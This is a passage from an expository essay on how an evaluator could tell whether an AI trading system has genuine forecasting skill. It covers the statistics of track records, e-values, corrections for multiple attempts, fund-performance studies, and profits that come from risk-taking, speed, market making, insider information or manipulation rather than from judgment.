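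The bets have to be independent, though. Menchero (2017), in *Rethinking the Fundamental Law of Active Management*, notes that many practitioners count each share in a portfolio as a separate bet, which usually makes the predicted ratio too high. Suppose an AI buys equal amounts of thirty shares because it expects spending on data centres to rise. If each pair of shares still has a correlation of 0.3 after the analyst subtracts the factor exposures, the thirty positions amount to only about three independent bets (30 / (1 + 29 × 0.3) = 3.1). Buying 300 such shares would raise the figure to only 3.3. The AI could reduce the problem by betting against some companies that share the same risk, but only if it had a reason to expect them to do worse than the others.

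A trader's skill can also rise and fall for all its bets at once. If an AI is too optimistic about company news in general, it will make the same mistake hundreds of times in a bad month. Menchero reproduces a formula by the researchers Zhuanxin Ding and Doug Martin that allows for this:

ratio per period = IC × √N / √(1 − IC² + Nσ²)

IC is the average skill per bet, N is the number of shares and σ is the standard deviation of skill from one period to the next. Suppose an AI ranks 500 shares every month with an average skill of 0.05 and a σ of 0.10. If its skill did not vary, its yearly ratio would be 3.9 and a five-month record would be enough. Because it does vary, the ratio is 1.6 and the record must be two and a half years long. Adding more shares cannot raise the yearly ratio above about 1.7, because the ratio for each period cannot exceed IC / σ. *Active Risk and Information Ratio*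 likewise recommends estimating the ratio as average skill divided by the variability of skill.

A trial's rules can also lengthen the required record. Menchero describes a "transfer coefficient", which is 1 for a trader who can act freely on every forecast and lower for one who can't. If a ban on short selling reduces it to 0.6, the ratio falls to 0.6 times its unrestricted value, and the record has to be 2.8 times as long.

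### Money as a measure of evidence

The required length can also be calculated in bets instead of years. Kelly (1956), in *A New Interpretation of Information Rate*, imagined a gambler who receives baseball results over an unreliable wire before anyone else. Kelly proved that the maximum growth rate of the gambler's money equals the rate at which the wire transmits information. The same mathematics applies to a gambler who has no wire but knows that the odds are wrong.

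If the price is p and the true chance is q, a Kelly bettor who knows q has an average growth rate per bet of

q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p))

The growth rate of the bettor's money is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. Suppose the price is 50% and the true chance is 54%. The bettor stakes 8% of their money each time, which multiplies it by 1.08 after a win and 0.92 after a loss. The growth rate is then 0.0032 nats per bet, where a nat is one unit of natural logarithm. Multiplying the money by 20 requires growth of ln 20, or about 3.0 nats, which takes about 935 bets at this rate.

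A twentyfold gain is significant because it would be unlikely if the price were right. The average multiplier would then be exactly 1, since 0.5 × 1.08 + 0.5 × 0.92 = 1, and no choice of stakes could change that. A bettor who starts with $1, never borrows and plans to stop on reaching $20 would end with at most $1 on average, so the chance of reaching $20 is at most 1 in 20. This is Ville's inequality, which the mathematician Jean Ville published in 1939. Statisticians call the bettor's multiplier an e-value, and an e-value of 20 is evidence at the 5% level against the hypothesis that the price was right.

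In *The Language of Betting as a Strategy for Statistical and Scientific Communication* (2019), the statistician Glenn Shafer proposed replacing p-values with the results of such bets. Shafer thought multiplying money by 5 might deserve attention, and multiplying it by 100 or 1,000 might be conclusive. The bettor has to declare each bet before the outcome, as in a live trial.

E-values let an evaluator check a trading record as often as they like and stop at any time, while the t-test assumes that the record's length was fixed in advance. If an evaluator checks t every day and stops as soon as it exceeds 1.645, even an unskilled trader will pass eventually. *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference* (Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues, 2022) notes that the mathematician William Feller saw this fallacy in research on extrasensory perception in 1940. E-values avoid it because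 Ville's inequality limits the chance that an unskilled bettor's money ever reaches the passing threshold.

The hedge fund Situational Awareness, for example, had multiplied its investors' money by about 5.4 by the end of June 2026. If we treat its trades as bets at fair prices, a fund with no edge had at most a 19% chance (1 / 5.39) of ever doing that. The fund's later losses don't change this figure because, as *Two ways game-theoretic probability can improve data analysis* (2023) explains, one divided by the highest multiplier so far is a valid p-value. But the e-value, which is the current multiplier, had fallen to 1.89 by September. Both figures overstate the evidence, because holding shares normally earns a reward for risk.

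This freedom to stop at any time makes a real edge harder to detect. *The Exact Ville Identity with Applications to E-Values* (de la Peña, Klass and colleagues, 2026) calculates the effect for a bettor with a true chance of 60% against a price of 50%, who needs about 150 bets for an expected log gain of ln 20. Such a bettor reaches 20 times the starting money within those 150 bets 64% of the time. If the price is right, only 2.95% of bettors do, so the test is stricter than its 5% limit requires. An evaluator who commits to stopping at 150 bets can lower the threshold to about 13.2 times the starting money, which raises the chance of detecting the edge to 71% and still keeps false alarms below 5%.

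The 54% bettor also has about a 64% chance of a twentyfold gain within 935 bets. Raising that chance to 80% takes roughly 1,400 bets, compared with about 960 for a fixed-length t-test. In half of all runs, however, the bettor reaches the twentyfold gain within about 720 bets, and the evaluator can stop early.

### Stakes and fees

An AI's account balance is usually a poor e-value, because few traders stake the full Kelly amount. A Kelly bettor with a yearly Sharpe ratio of 1 would have a volatility of about 100%. If the same trader kept volatility at 10%, the account would grow by only about 9.5% a year above the risk-free rate and would take more than 30 years to reach 20 times its starting value. An evaluator can instead calculate what Kelly stakes on the AI's recorded forecasts would have earned. This is legitimate as long as the evaluator chose the staking rule before the outcomes were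 known.

Overconfidence can still hide a real edge, as it did for the trader who said 70%. If the price is 50%, the true chance is 52% and the AI always says 54%, its money doesn't grow. One remedy is to split the starting dollar in advance, equally among three accounts that stake 2%, 4% and 8%. The total is always at least a third of what the best of the three rules would have produced with the whole dollar. Ramdas and colleagues describe this as the method of mixtures, and it works because the average of several e-values is also an e-value.

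Fees greatly slow the growth. The figures below are for the AI that correctly estimates a 54% probability when the price is 50 cents, and they assume it reduces its stakes to allow for the fee.

| Fee per $1 contract | Growth per bet, in nats | Bets needed for a twentyfold gain |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0032 | 935 |
| 1 cent | 0.0018 | 1,660 |
| 2 cents | 0.0008 | 3,730 |
| 3 cents | 0.0002 | 14,900 |

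The AI's bankroll grows at a rate roughly proportional to the square of its edge after fees, so a fee that takes half the edge makes the test about four times as long. A fee of 4 cents leaves no edge, so the AI shouldn't bet.

An evaluator interested only in judgment could calculate the gains without fees, but would need to interpret the result carefully. If traders can sell a contract at 49 cents and buy it at 51, the midpoint is 50 cents. The true chance could be 50.8%, and no one could profit from the difference. An AI that spotted many such gaps would have a large e-value against the midpoint without having found a profitable trade.

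### When the trader keeps being replaced

A human investor usually remains roughly the same person throughout a track record, but AI companies replace their leading models within months, so a ten-year record from an AI fund would belong to many different systems. If a model trades for six months before its successor takes over, it needs an annualized Sharpe ratio of about 3.5 for an 80% chance of passing the 5% test. With a ratio of 2, which would be excellent, it has a 41% chance. A model can produce a convincing record in six months if it makes many independent bets a day, but not if it makes a few large judgments a year.

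An evaluator can combine the results of successive versions of an AI to test whether any of them knew more than the market. Shafer shows that the e-values of separate bettors can be multiplied if each bettor takes over the money left by the last. Suppose version A multiplies the money by 8, version B then multiplies it by 5, and version C loses half of it. The combined e-value is 8 × 5 × 0.5 = 20, which is evidence at the 5% level that at least one version had an edge. It may also suggest that the developer knows how to build good traders. But anyone who uses the AI today will get version C, whose own e-value is 0.5.

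The developer can switch versions at any time and for any reason, including losses, as long as those losses stay in the record. A developer who gives ten versions $1 each, loses everything on nine and publishes only the one that reached $20 has turned $10 into $20. If several versions bet on the same events at the same time, the evaluator should average their e-values instead of multiplying them, because the results aren't independent.

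The newest version is harder to evaluate. Suppose earlier versions had an average ratio of 2, and the new one has shown a ratio of 1 over six months. The new record has a standard error of about 1.4, so the evaluator has to decide how much weight to give the earlier versions. If true ratios typically differ by 0.5 from one version to the next, the best estimate for the new version is about 1.9. If they differ by 2, the best estimate is about 1.3. The evaluator can't tell from a few short records which of these is closer to the truth, and so has to rely partly on knowing what the developer changed. Adding a new search tool to the same underlying model presumably changes the true ratio less than switching to a newly trained model.

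Unlike a retired fund manager, an old model can keep trading on paper if the developer preserves it. Comparing the old and new versions over the same days removes much of the luck they share. Suppose each has a volatility of 10%, their returns have a correlation of 0.9, and the new version's true return is 5 percentage points a year higher. If the versions traded on separate dates, detecting the difference with 80% power at the 5% threshold would take almost 50 years of trading by each. If they traded side by side, it would take about five years, which is far longer than either model is likely to stay in use.

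## What do human track records teach about luck and skill?

The calculations so far assume that the evaluator chose the trader before seeing any results. In practice, people usually hear about traders because of their results. Suppose 1,000 traders have no skill and each has an even chance of beating a benchmark in any given year. About 500 will beat it in the first year, about 250 will beat it again in the second, and about 31 will beat it five years running. Over ten years, there is a 62% chance that at least one will beat it all ten years.

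The same thing happens when one developer tries many strategies. Bailey, Borwein and colleagues (2014), in *Pseudo-Mathematics and Financial Charlatanism*, give a formula for how well the best of N independent strategies will do on average if none of them has any skill:

best z-score ≈ (1 − γ) Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/N) + γ Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/(Ne))

The z-score is the number of standard deviations by which a result exceeds the unskilled average. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a z-score on the bell curve, γ is about 0.577, and e is about 2.718. Dividing the z-score by the square root of the record's length in years gives a yearly Sharpe ratio.

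| Unskilled strategies tried | Best z-score, on average | Yearly Sharpe ratio it shows after nine months | Years until the best ratio averages only 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.6 | 1.8 | 2.5 |
| 45 | 2.2 | 2.6 | 5 |
| 500 | 3.1 | 3.5 | 9.3 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.9 | 5.6 | 24 |

A ratio of 3.5 would be outstanding for a hedge fund, but the winner of a nine-month contest with 500 unskilled entrants would have roughly the same ratio. The best z-score grows slowly with the number of attempts, however, so even a million attempts would very rarely produce a z-score of 10.

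Outsiders often don't know how many attempts there were. Fund companies commonly give new funds seed money and open them to the public only if the early returns are attractive, which causes what economists call incubation bias. An AI developer could do the same with copies of a model.

### Counting the attempts

Bailey and López de Prado (2014), in *The Deflated Sharpe Ratio*, propose a correction for this kind of selection. The analyst first calculates SR₀, the Sharpe ratio that the best of N unskilled strategies would reach on average. This is the best z-score from the formula above, multiplied by the standard deviation of the strategies' Sharpe ratios. The analyst then compares the winner's ratio, SR, with SR₀ instead of with zero:

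DSR = Φ((SR − SR₀) √(T − 1) / √(1 − γ₃SR + (γ₄ − 1)SR²/4))

T is the number of returns, and both ratios are per period, not per year. The denominator allows for skewness and fat tails in the same way as in the previous section. For a nine-month record with a yearly ratio of 3.5, the result is about 99.9% if the developer tried only one strategy and about 50% if the developer chose the best of 500.

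To reach 95% on the deflated ratio, the best of 500 would need a yearly ratio of about 5.4. An unskilled field of 500 would produce such a winner only about once in 1,500 contests, so this test is much stricter than one with a 5% false-positive rate. The older Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% threshold by the number of attempts, would require a ratio of about 4.3. That is enough to test whether the winner has any skill. The deflated ratio is stricter because it tests whether the winner's true ratio exceeds what luck alone would have given the best of the field.

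Both corrections need an accurate count of attempts. *What survives honest evaluation?* (2026), which assesses trading strategies found by language models, takes N from a ledger that records every distinct strategy the search evaluated, so the count doesn't depend on anyone's memory. In *Thinking Fast, Trading Late* (2026), the ledger held 545 trials and the test lasted 139 days, which put SR₀ at 0.26 per day, or about 4.1 per year, and none of the strategies came close to it. That hurdle may have been too high, because the formula assumes independent trials and many of the 545 were probably variations on one another. Bailey and colleagues suggest estimating how many independent trials a set of similar ones is equivalent to, but that estimate is another judgment a developer could get wrong or exploit.

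Academic finance has the same problem on a larger scale. *… and the Cross-Section of Expected Returns* (Harvey, Liu and Zhu, 2014) catalogued 316 factors that researchers had proposed to explain why some shares return more than others. Failed tests rarely appear in journals, so nobody knows how many other factors researchers tried. Harvey and colleagues concluded that a new factor should have a t-statistic above 3, instead of the usual 2, and that most claimed findings in financial economics are probably false.

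Chen and Zimmermann (2018) disagree in *Publication Bias and the Cross-Section of Stock Returns*. They studied 156 portfolios based on published predictors and found that correcting for publication bias reduced the returns by only 12%. The returns varied too much between predictors for chance to explain, which suggests that many of the predictors were real. In that case, a t-statistic threshold of 1.8 is enough. The right threshold therefore depends on how common real skill is among the candidates, and nobody yet knows how common it is among AI traders. Even a t-statistic of 3 may not be enough to show that the winner of a large contest is skilled, since there is about a 49% chance that at least one of 500 unskilled entrants will exceed it.

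### A simulated industry with no skill

Mutual funds provide thousands of long records, including those of many mediocre managers. *Luck versus Skill in the Cross-Section of Mutual Fund Returns* (Fama and French, 2010) used 3,156 funds that invested mainly in American shares between January 1984 and September 2006. Fama and French estimated each fund's alpha and subtracted it from the fund's monthly returns, which kept the ups and downs but made the alpha exactly zero.

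Fama and French then drew 273 months at random, with repeats allowed, and estimated every fund's alpha again on those months. They used the same months for every fund, so funds that tended to rise and fall together still did. After 10,000 repetitions, they knew how the t-statistics would be spread if all the differences between funds came from luck.

| Position among the funds | t-statistic with luck alone | Actual, after fees | Actual, before fees |
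|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom 5% | −1.71 | −2.84 | −2.19 |
| Middle | −0.01 | −0.62 | −0.06 |
| Top 5% | 1.68 | 1.54 | 2.04 |
| Top 1% | 2.45 | 2.47 | 3.03 |

After fees, the top 1% of funds did about as well as the luckiest 1% would have in an industry where every manager had just enough skill to cover costs. Before fees, the best funds did better and the worst did worse than would be expected from luck alone. Some managers had skill, but most of the extra return they earned went to fees.

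Fama and French estimate that true alphas before fees have a standard deviation of about 1.25% a year, which would mean that only about 2.3% of funds have a true alpha above 2.5%. Cochrane, an economist, explains in notes on the study that the observed spread of results combines luck and true skill. Suppose a fund shows an alpha of 5% with a standard error of 2%, which gives a t-statistic of 2.5. If true alphas vary around zero with a standard deviation of 1.25%, the best estimate of this fund's alpha is only 1.4%. *Inference on effect size after multiple hypothesis testing* (2025) develops formal methods for estimating the alphas of funds that a test has identified as winners.

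Costs and luck might also explain why about 86% of active funds trailed the S&P 500 over ten years in the data that Tang cites. If every fund matched the index on average before costs, lost 1% a year to costs, and randomly strayed from the index by about 3% a year, about 15% would still beat it over ten years. The 14% that did could therefore have done so without skill.

The simulation could also have missed some skilled managers. In 2006, Robert Kosowski and colleagues had used a similar method and found 29 funds with an alpha of at least 10% a year over five years, when luck would have produced nine. To find out why the two studies disagreed, Harvey and Liu (2022), in *Luck versus Skill in the Cross Section of Mutual Fund Returns*, tested both methods on artificial data in which they knew which funds were skilled. The Kosowski method too often identified unskilled funds as skilled. The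 Fama-French method usually missed the skilled funds, largely because funds with short histories produced extreme results in the simulation, which raised the threshold for all the others.

In one of these experiments, Harvey and Liu gave 5% of the funds an information ratio of 0.75 over five years. The original Fama-French method, with the single best fund as the test statistic, detected skill only 5.6% of the time. Restricting it to funds with complete records raised this to 22.4%. The best skilled fund had an average t-statistic of 2.94, compared with 2.65 for the best unskilled one. But the highest alpha was larger on average among the unskilled funds, at 13.6% compared with 11.1% among the skilled ones, so someone who picked the fund with the highest alpha would often have picked a lucky one.

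### How many winners are lucky?

*False Discoveries in Mutual Fund Performance* (Barras, Scaillet and Wermers, 2010) estimates the share of skilled funds without trying to identify each one. It starts from the p-value of each fund's alpha. Funds with a true alpha of zero have p-values spread evenly between 0 and 1. Funds with a large positive or negative alpha mostly have p-values close to 0.

Nearly all p-values above 0.6 should therefore come from zero-alpha funds. If 30% of funds fall in that range, which covers 40% of the scale, zero-alpha funds make up 0.30 / 0.40, or 75%, of all funds. At a 10% significance level, 5% of those zero-alpha funds will look significantly good by luck, which is 3.75% of all funds. If 5.6% of all funds look significantly good, about two thirds of them were lucky, and only the remaining 1.85% of all funds are skilled.

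Barras and colleagues applied this method to 2,076 American share funds from 1975 to 2006. They concluded that 75.4% had zero alpha after expenses, 24.0% had negative alpha and 0.6% had positive alpha, down from 14.4% in early 1990. Before expenses, 9.6% had positive alpha. That figure is more relevant to judgment, because fees don't affect how well a manager picks shares. They also found some evidence that skill lasts, since choosing funds each year with a control for false discoveries would have earned an alpha of 1.45% a year between 1980 and 2006.

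The estimate of 0.6% is probably too low. Andrikogiannopoulou and Papakonstantinou (2019), in *Reassessing False Discoveries in Mutual Fund Performance*, point out that funds with modest skill can have p-values anywhere between 0 and 1, so the method counts many of them as zero-alpha. In their simulations, it misclassified 65% of funds whose true alpha was 2% or −2% a year, and even 200 years of data might not fix this. They also found the original results inconsistent. Expenses average about 1% a year, so if 75% of funds had zero alpha after expenses, at least 75% should have had positive alpha before expenses, but the original estimate was 10%. Researchers are still refining these methods, as in *Optimal Radial Weighting for Robust Mutual Fund Selection* (2026).

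Evaluators of AI traders should expect the same difficulty. Correcting for luck among hundreds of entrants makes it easy to miss the few with a modest but real edge, so finding no statistically significant winner would not show that none of the entrants has an edge.

### Two records that luck doesn't explain

A few human records are strong enough to survive any of these corrections. One is that of the Medallion fund, run by Renaissance Technologies, the investment firm founded by the mathematician Jim Simons. Institutional Investor's *Famed Medallion Fund Stretches Explanation to the Limit Professor Claims* reports that, before fees, the fund returned an average of 66% a year from its start in 1988 to 2018 and had no losing years. Duprey (2026), in *The Greatest Fund Ever?*, gives its fees as 5% of assets and 44% of profits. Even so, Morningstar's *Medallion Fund Is Like No Other* (2020)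 puts the return after costs at 35% to 40% a year.

The finance professor Bradford Cornell analysed these figures in a December 2019 paper. According to LeCompte's summary, *Proof of Superior Investment Expertise?*, Medallion's compound return of 63.3% a year exceeded the 39.8% that perfect timing of the stock market would have earned. The gap between the fund's average return of 66% and its compound return implies a volatility of about 30%. That gives a Sharpe ratio of about 2 and, over 31 years, a t-statistic of about 11. The best of a million unskilled funds would have a t-statistic of only 4.9 on average. Ordinary risk-taking does not explain the profit either, because Cornell found that the fund's exposures to the market and to common styles were negative. PWL Capital (2020) also notes part of this finding.

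The record is still hard to interpret. The figures come from a 2019 book by the journalist Gregory Zuckerman, and Renaissance's employees have sworn to keep its methods secret. Cornell calculated that $100 invested in 1988 would have become $398.7 million before fees. But no one could have reinvested all the profits, because Renaissance limits the fund's size, reportedly to about $10 billion. In comments carried by The 7 Circles' *Renaissance*, Zuckerman attributes much of the return to plentiful, cheap borrowing, which increases profits without raising the Sharpe ratio.

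Renaissance also runs funds for outside investors, and Cornell found their returns "relatively mundane". Institutional Investor reported that these funds trailed Medallion by about 17 to 19 percentage points in the early months of 2020. Renaissance's expertise evidently doesn't work equally well in every kind of trading. Medallion makes thousands of short-term bets, so its success is weak evidence that Renaissance's staff could judge a company's prospects over ten years.

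Warren Buffett's record at Berkshire Hathaway comes from much larger investments held for much longer. According to Trading Game's *Why the Medallion Fund is the Greatest Money-Making Machine of All Time*, $1 invested in Berkshire in 1988 grew to about $100 by 2018, compared with $20 in the S&P 500. Those figures work out to about 16% and 10% a year. Berkshire's market value has since passed $1 trillion.

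*Buffett's Alpha*, by Andrea Frazzini, David Kabiller and Lasse Pedersen, finds that Berkshire had a Sharpe ratio of 0.79 between 1976 and 2017. It estimates that Buffett borrowed enough to hold about $1.70 of investments for each $1 of capital. Berkshire's alpha was significant by traditional measures, but not after also controlling for two investment styles, one favouring low-risk shares and the other high-quality companies. The paper concludes that Buffett's returns were a reward for using borrowed money to buy cheap, safe, high-quality shares, rather than luck or magic.

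Buffett may still have had good judgment, because economists described those two styles decades after he had started to profit from them, and nobody in 1976 could buy an index fund that followed them. An AI might likewise discover a source of return that analysts later add to their models, and its past alpha would then shrink or disappear. An evaluator should therefore ask which factors investors knew about when the AI made its trades.

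### What would count as superhuman?

An AI that beat liquid markets for decades would only match these human records. Showing that it is better than the best people and firms takes much longer than showing that it has skill. Suppose an AI has a true Sharpe ratio of 3, the best human firm has a true ratio of 2, and their returns are independent and equally volatile. At the 5% significance level, an 80% chance of showing that the AI's profits are not just luck takes about eight months of returns, while the same chance of showing that the AI is better than the firm takes about 12 years.

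A fair comparison would also require the AI and the firm to trade the same markets over the same period, with similar amounts of money and the same data. A return of 66% on $10,000 is much less impressive than the same return on $10 billion, because small orders barely affect prices. The developer would also have to disclose every version of the AI it ran. The evaluator could reach a conclusion sooner by asking both sides to forecast the same events and comparing their accuracy directly.

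It is debatable whether Medallion's record counts as human. *Renaissance Technologies*, from Harvard's D3, describes a business that depends on extensive computing power, huge datasets, and a team of mathematicians, computer scientists and physicists. Duprey reports that Medallion's returns before fees rose from 62% to between 75% and 80% a year after Simons stepped back in 2010, and credits the firm's system more than any one person. A skilled investor with the same data and ordinary software would be a fairer comparison than Renaissance for testing whether an AI thinks better than an individual.

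For the problem of overseeing AI, though, a firm like Renaissance is the right standard. The people who check an advanced AI's work will have computers and colleagues too, and together they may catch its mistakes even if it can outperform each of them alone. The AI will usually also have engineers who choose its data, write its instructions and limit its risks, so comparing its profits with those of a lone investor would credit the AI with the engineers' work.

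## Which profits need no good judgment?

Luck cannot explain a record like Medallion's, but a trader can make repeatable profits without judging the future better than anyone else. An evaluator can find and subtract some of these profits using the trading record alone. To distinguish the others from foresight, the evaluator has to examine the individual trades.

### Pay for bearing known risks

A factor regression removes the reward for bearing market risk when a trader's exposure to the market is steady. It works less well when that exposure changes, because it estimates a single average exposure for the whole record.

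Foster, Stine and Young (2011), in *A Markov Test for Alpha*, construct an extreme case in which a fund borrows to invest twice its capital in the American stock market from January 1926 to June 1968, then bets against the market just as heavily until December 2010. Its average exposure is zero, so a regression over the full period attributes none of its returns to the market. By mid-1968 the fund has grown 226-fold. An evaluator who combined that peak with the full-period exposure of zero would conclude that an unskilled fund had at most a 1 in 226 chance of growing so much. That conclusion would be wrong because the bound comes from Ville's inequality, which assumes fair bets, and a bet on the whole market normally earns a reward for risk.

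An evaluator who can see the AI's holdings could subtract the market's return on each day's exposure, but that would also erase the profit from correctly anticipating a crash. Foster and colleagues count successful market timing as skill. To keep that profit in the record, the evaluator could subtract only the normal return for the AI's exposure, say 6% a year when it is fully invested in shares. The record would then still include the market's swings, so skill would take longer to detect, and choosing 6% would reintroduce the joint hypothesis problem.

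### Losses that haven't happened yet

A trader can also take a risk that doesn't show up in the record until it causes a disaster. *The Hedge Fund Game* (Foster and Young, 2007) gives the example of an imaginary manager, Oz, who starts a fund with $100 million. Oz picks an event with a 10% chance of happening within a year, such as a very large rise in share prices, and sells contracts that pay $1 million each if it happens. The fair price of each contract is $100,000.

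Oz keeps enough money in the fund to pay every buyer. He needs $1 million for each contract and has $100 million plus the $100,000 he gets for each one, so he can sell about 111 contracts for a total of $11.1 million. The fund gains 11.1% plus interest if the event doesn't happen, and loses everything except the interest if it does. Before interest, the fund's average value after a year is 0.9 × $111.1 million, or $100 million, so Oz has no edge. But he has a 59% chance (0.9⁵) of getting through five years without a payout, in which case the fund will have grown by 69% before interest. An AI could do the same on a prediction market by putting all its money into a fairly priced 90-cent contract each year.

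Foster and Young prove that an unskilled trader can copy any series of returns above a benchmark, with a probability of one divided by the total growth in excess of that benchmark. The trader doesn't need to know how a skilled manager would earn those returns. The table gives the chance of copying a steady excess return without a crash.

| Excess return per year | Over 5 years | Over 10 years | Over 20 years |
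|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 86% | 74% | 55% |
| 5% | 78% | 61% | 38% |
| 10% | 62% | 39% | 15% |
| 20% | 40% | 16% | 3% |

Asking for daily instead of yearly returns doesn't change these chances, because the total growth is the same.

An ordinary t-test can be badly wrong about a fund that repeatedly accepts a small risk of bankruptcy in exchange for a small gain. Foster and colleagues invented one that took this risk for gains of 2%, and its t-statistic was 17, compared with about 11 for Medallion. They also describe a version with random variation added so that its returns look like a bell curve. This version appears to have an alpha of about 4% a year and typically goes bankrupt after about 25 years.

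Their remedy is to subtract the risk-free rate and the market exposure, compound what is left, and require it to grow twentyfold for significance at the 5% level. An e-value has the same threshold, but they apply it only to the final value because of funds like the one that peaked in 1968. The fund with a t-statistic of 17 gets a p-value of 0.14, which isn't significant. Berkshire Hathaway, from November 1976 to December 2010, gets 0.013, or 0.00095 when the test averages over several levels of borrowing. Even that isn't significant if someone picked Berkshire as the best of 500 shares, since the Bonferroni correction raises it to 0.475. The stricter test sometimes misses skill that the t-test would have caught, but this happens less than 30% of the time at a 1% threshold if returns follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale and the level of borrowing is right.

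Foster and Young show that financial penalties for failure don't separate skilled traders from unskilled ones. Suppose an investor requires anyone managing a fund for five years to put down a $10 million deposit, which the investor keeps if the fund crashes. A manager who can reliably beat the benchmark by 11.1% a year could make $6.9 million by investing the deposit privately, so the investor has to offer a higher fee than that to attract that manager. At a fee of exactly $6.9 million, the unskilled Oz has a 59% chance of gaining $6.9 million and a 41% chance of losing $10 million, so he breaks even on average. Any fee high enough to attract the skilled manager therefore gives Oz an expected profit, and attracts him too.

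The published version of this work, *Gaming performance fees by portfolio managers* (2010), concludes that no pay scheme can separate skilled from unskilled managers based on their returns alone. Postponing or reclaiming bonuses doesn't solve the problem unless managers also disclose their positions. Disclosure should be easy to arrange with an AI trader. An evaluator who can see that the trader has all its money in a single 90-cent contract can identify the risk before any loss occurs.

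A trader found to be taking hidden risks may still be skilled. In the model in *Rewarding Trading Skills without Inducing Gambling* (Makarov and Plantin, 2015), even skilled managers may give up good trades to take hidden risks, because steady gains impress investors.

### Scores that punish large losses

Pay schemes can always be gamed in this way, but Foster and Young note that some performance measures cannot. The best known comes from William Goetzmann and three colleagues in *Portfolio Performance Manipulation and Manipulation-proof Performance Measures* (2007). For periods of length Δt years, it is:

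score = ln(average of ((1 + r) / (1 + r_f))^(1 − γ)) / ((1 − γ)Δt)

Here r is the fund's return in each period, r_f is the risk-free return, and γ sets how heavily the score penalizes risk. Maillard (2017) reports in *Manipulation-Proof Performance Measure and the Cost of Tail Risk* that Goetzmann's group suggested a γ of 2 or 3, and that Morningstar uses 3 in a very similar measure for rating funds.

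With γ at 3, the formula averages one divided by the square of each period's growth, and a higher average means a lower score. A year in which the fund halves contributes 4, while one in which it doubles contributes only 0.25. Suppose Oz puts only half the fund into his scheme, so that it gains 5.6% above the risk-free rate in nine years out of ten and loses half its value in the other. His average excess return is zero, but his long-run score is −9.4% a year, below the zero he would score by leaving the money in government bonds.

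Oz scores 5.4% a year in the 59% of five-year records that contain no disaster. Under this measure, he can't raise his average score without skill. But like the skewness correction for the Sharpe ratio, the measure can't detect a loss that hasn't occurred.

Even after losses occur, the score can penalize them only lightly. Maillard found that, for a fund about as volatile as a typical share portfolio, a skewness of −1 increased the penalty for risk by only about 3%, which would lower the yearly score by roughly 0.2 percentage points. The effect was greater for more volatile funds.

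González, Papageorgiou and Skinner (2016), in *Persistent Doubt*, found that hedge funds with high Sharpe ratios kept outperforming mediocre ones. This persistence was weaker when they ranked the funds by a version of the manipulation-proof measure instead.

### Speed and standing ready to trade

A program that reads an announcement in a fraction of a second can buy before the price moves, even if every other trader would reach the same conclusion a minute later. A trader can also profit without predicting the event at all. If a contract that pays $1 when an event happens costs 48 cents, and the opposite contract costs 49 cents, a trader can buy both for 97 cents and receive $1 whatever happens. *Information Leakage at Population Scale* (2026) cites an estimate of about $40 million in profits from this and similar strategies on the prediction market Polymarket. In DL News, Tim Craig describes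 a related opportunity in linked contracts, such as one on a team's semi-final and another on the final.

A trader can also copy prices from another market. *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (2026) examines a trader who treated Polymarket's prices as correct and bet against those on its rival, Kalshi, during the American presidential election campaign. This trader would have gained 73 cents per dollar on the national presidential contracts without knowing anything about politics. But the same approach lost money on the races for governor, and a single presidential result is too little evidence that it works.

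An evaluator can remove most of the profit from speed by recalculating each trade at a later price. If the AI buys at 51 cents and the price is 60 cents ten minutes later, the evaluator treats the purchase price as 60 cents. Profits that remain after a one-day delay didn't depend on being first. However, this method also removes the profit from an excellent judgment that other traders reach ten minutes later.

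Traders can also earn money by offering both to buy and to sell. A market maker might offer to buy a contract at 49 cents and sell it at 51. If one customer sells and another buys, the market maker gains 2 cents without having an opinion on the event. *Optimal Market Making in Prediction Markets* (2026) explains that this gap compensates the market maker for the risk of holding contracts between the two trades.

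Much of the profit on Polymarket appears to go to patient traders. *Who Wins and Who Loses in Prediction Markets?*, by Akey, Grégoire and colleagues, covers 588 million trades and reports that the top 1% of profitable users took 76.5% of the profits. Successful traders tended to use limit orders, where the trader names a price and waits for someone to accept it, while unsuccessful traders tended to use market orders, which trade immediately at the best price available.

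These profits can look like successful forecasting. Zang, Andrade and Nakajima (2026), in *Who Aggregates Information?*, examined about a day of trading in five-minute contracts on the price of Bitcoin. The regular market makers made 9% of their profit by buying and selling before the contracts ended and 91% by holding contracts until they paid out. Zang and colleagues argue that impatient customers overpaid for one side and the market makers held the other. Recognising that a crowd is overpaying takes some judgment, so it would be wrong to dismiss all of this profit. But an evaluator who wants to exclude profit earned by waiting for impatient customers can require the AI to trade only at prices that others have already offered.

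### Information that other traders lack

In April 2026, US prosecutors charged an army master sergeant with using classified information about an American operation in Venezuela to make about $409,881 on Polymarket. According to *Per-Market Information Leakage and Order-Flow Skill* (2026), this was the first federal indictment for insider trading on a prediction market, and it covered just thirteen trades. If the charge is true, the trades were profitable because of what the sergeant knew, and someone with very poor judgment could have profited from the same information.

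Insider trading may be widespread. *ForesightFlow* (2026) cites Mitts and Ofir's estimate of about $143 million in anomalous profits on Polymarket over two years. The estimate comes from a statistical screen for suspicious bets, so it probably includes profits from some bets that were only lucky or well researched. *Information Leakage at Population Scale* reports that 87.5% of documented insider cases involved contracts on whether something would happen by a certain date. An evaluator should therefore be suspicious if an AI's profits come from a few well-timed bets on such contracts.

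Private information is easier to rule out with an AI than with a person, because the developer can record every document the AI receives. But the AI may still profit from other people's private information. Polymarket publishes its trades on a public ledger, under pseudonyms, and ACDC's *Insider Risks in Polymarket Political Markets* (2026) warns that fast traders can spot likely insiders there and profit by following them. An AI could do this using only public information, without knowing anything about the events. To exclude such profits, the evaluator could hide the trading data and have the AI commit to a probability before it sees the price.

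### Moving the price or the outcome

A trader can sometimes profit by making a prediction come true. Polymarket's five-minute Bitcoin contracts pay $1 if Bitcoin ends the period higher than it started. Someone who holds many of them can buy Bitcoin in the final seconds to push up the price that decides the bet. Dai, Jia and Yu (2026), in *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets*, found signs of this on a large scale. After the contracts launched in February 2026, net buying or selling of Bitcoin in the last ten seconds rose by about 50% on the exchange Binance, and part of the price movement reversed soon afterwards. Bets with at least a 90% chance of winning, according to market prices, normally lost 1% of the time, but lost 34% of the time when a large late push went against them.

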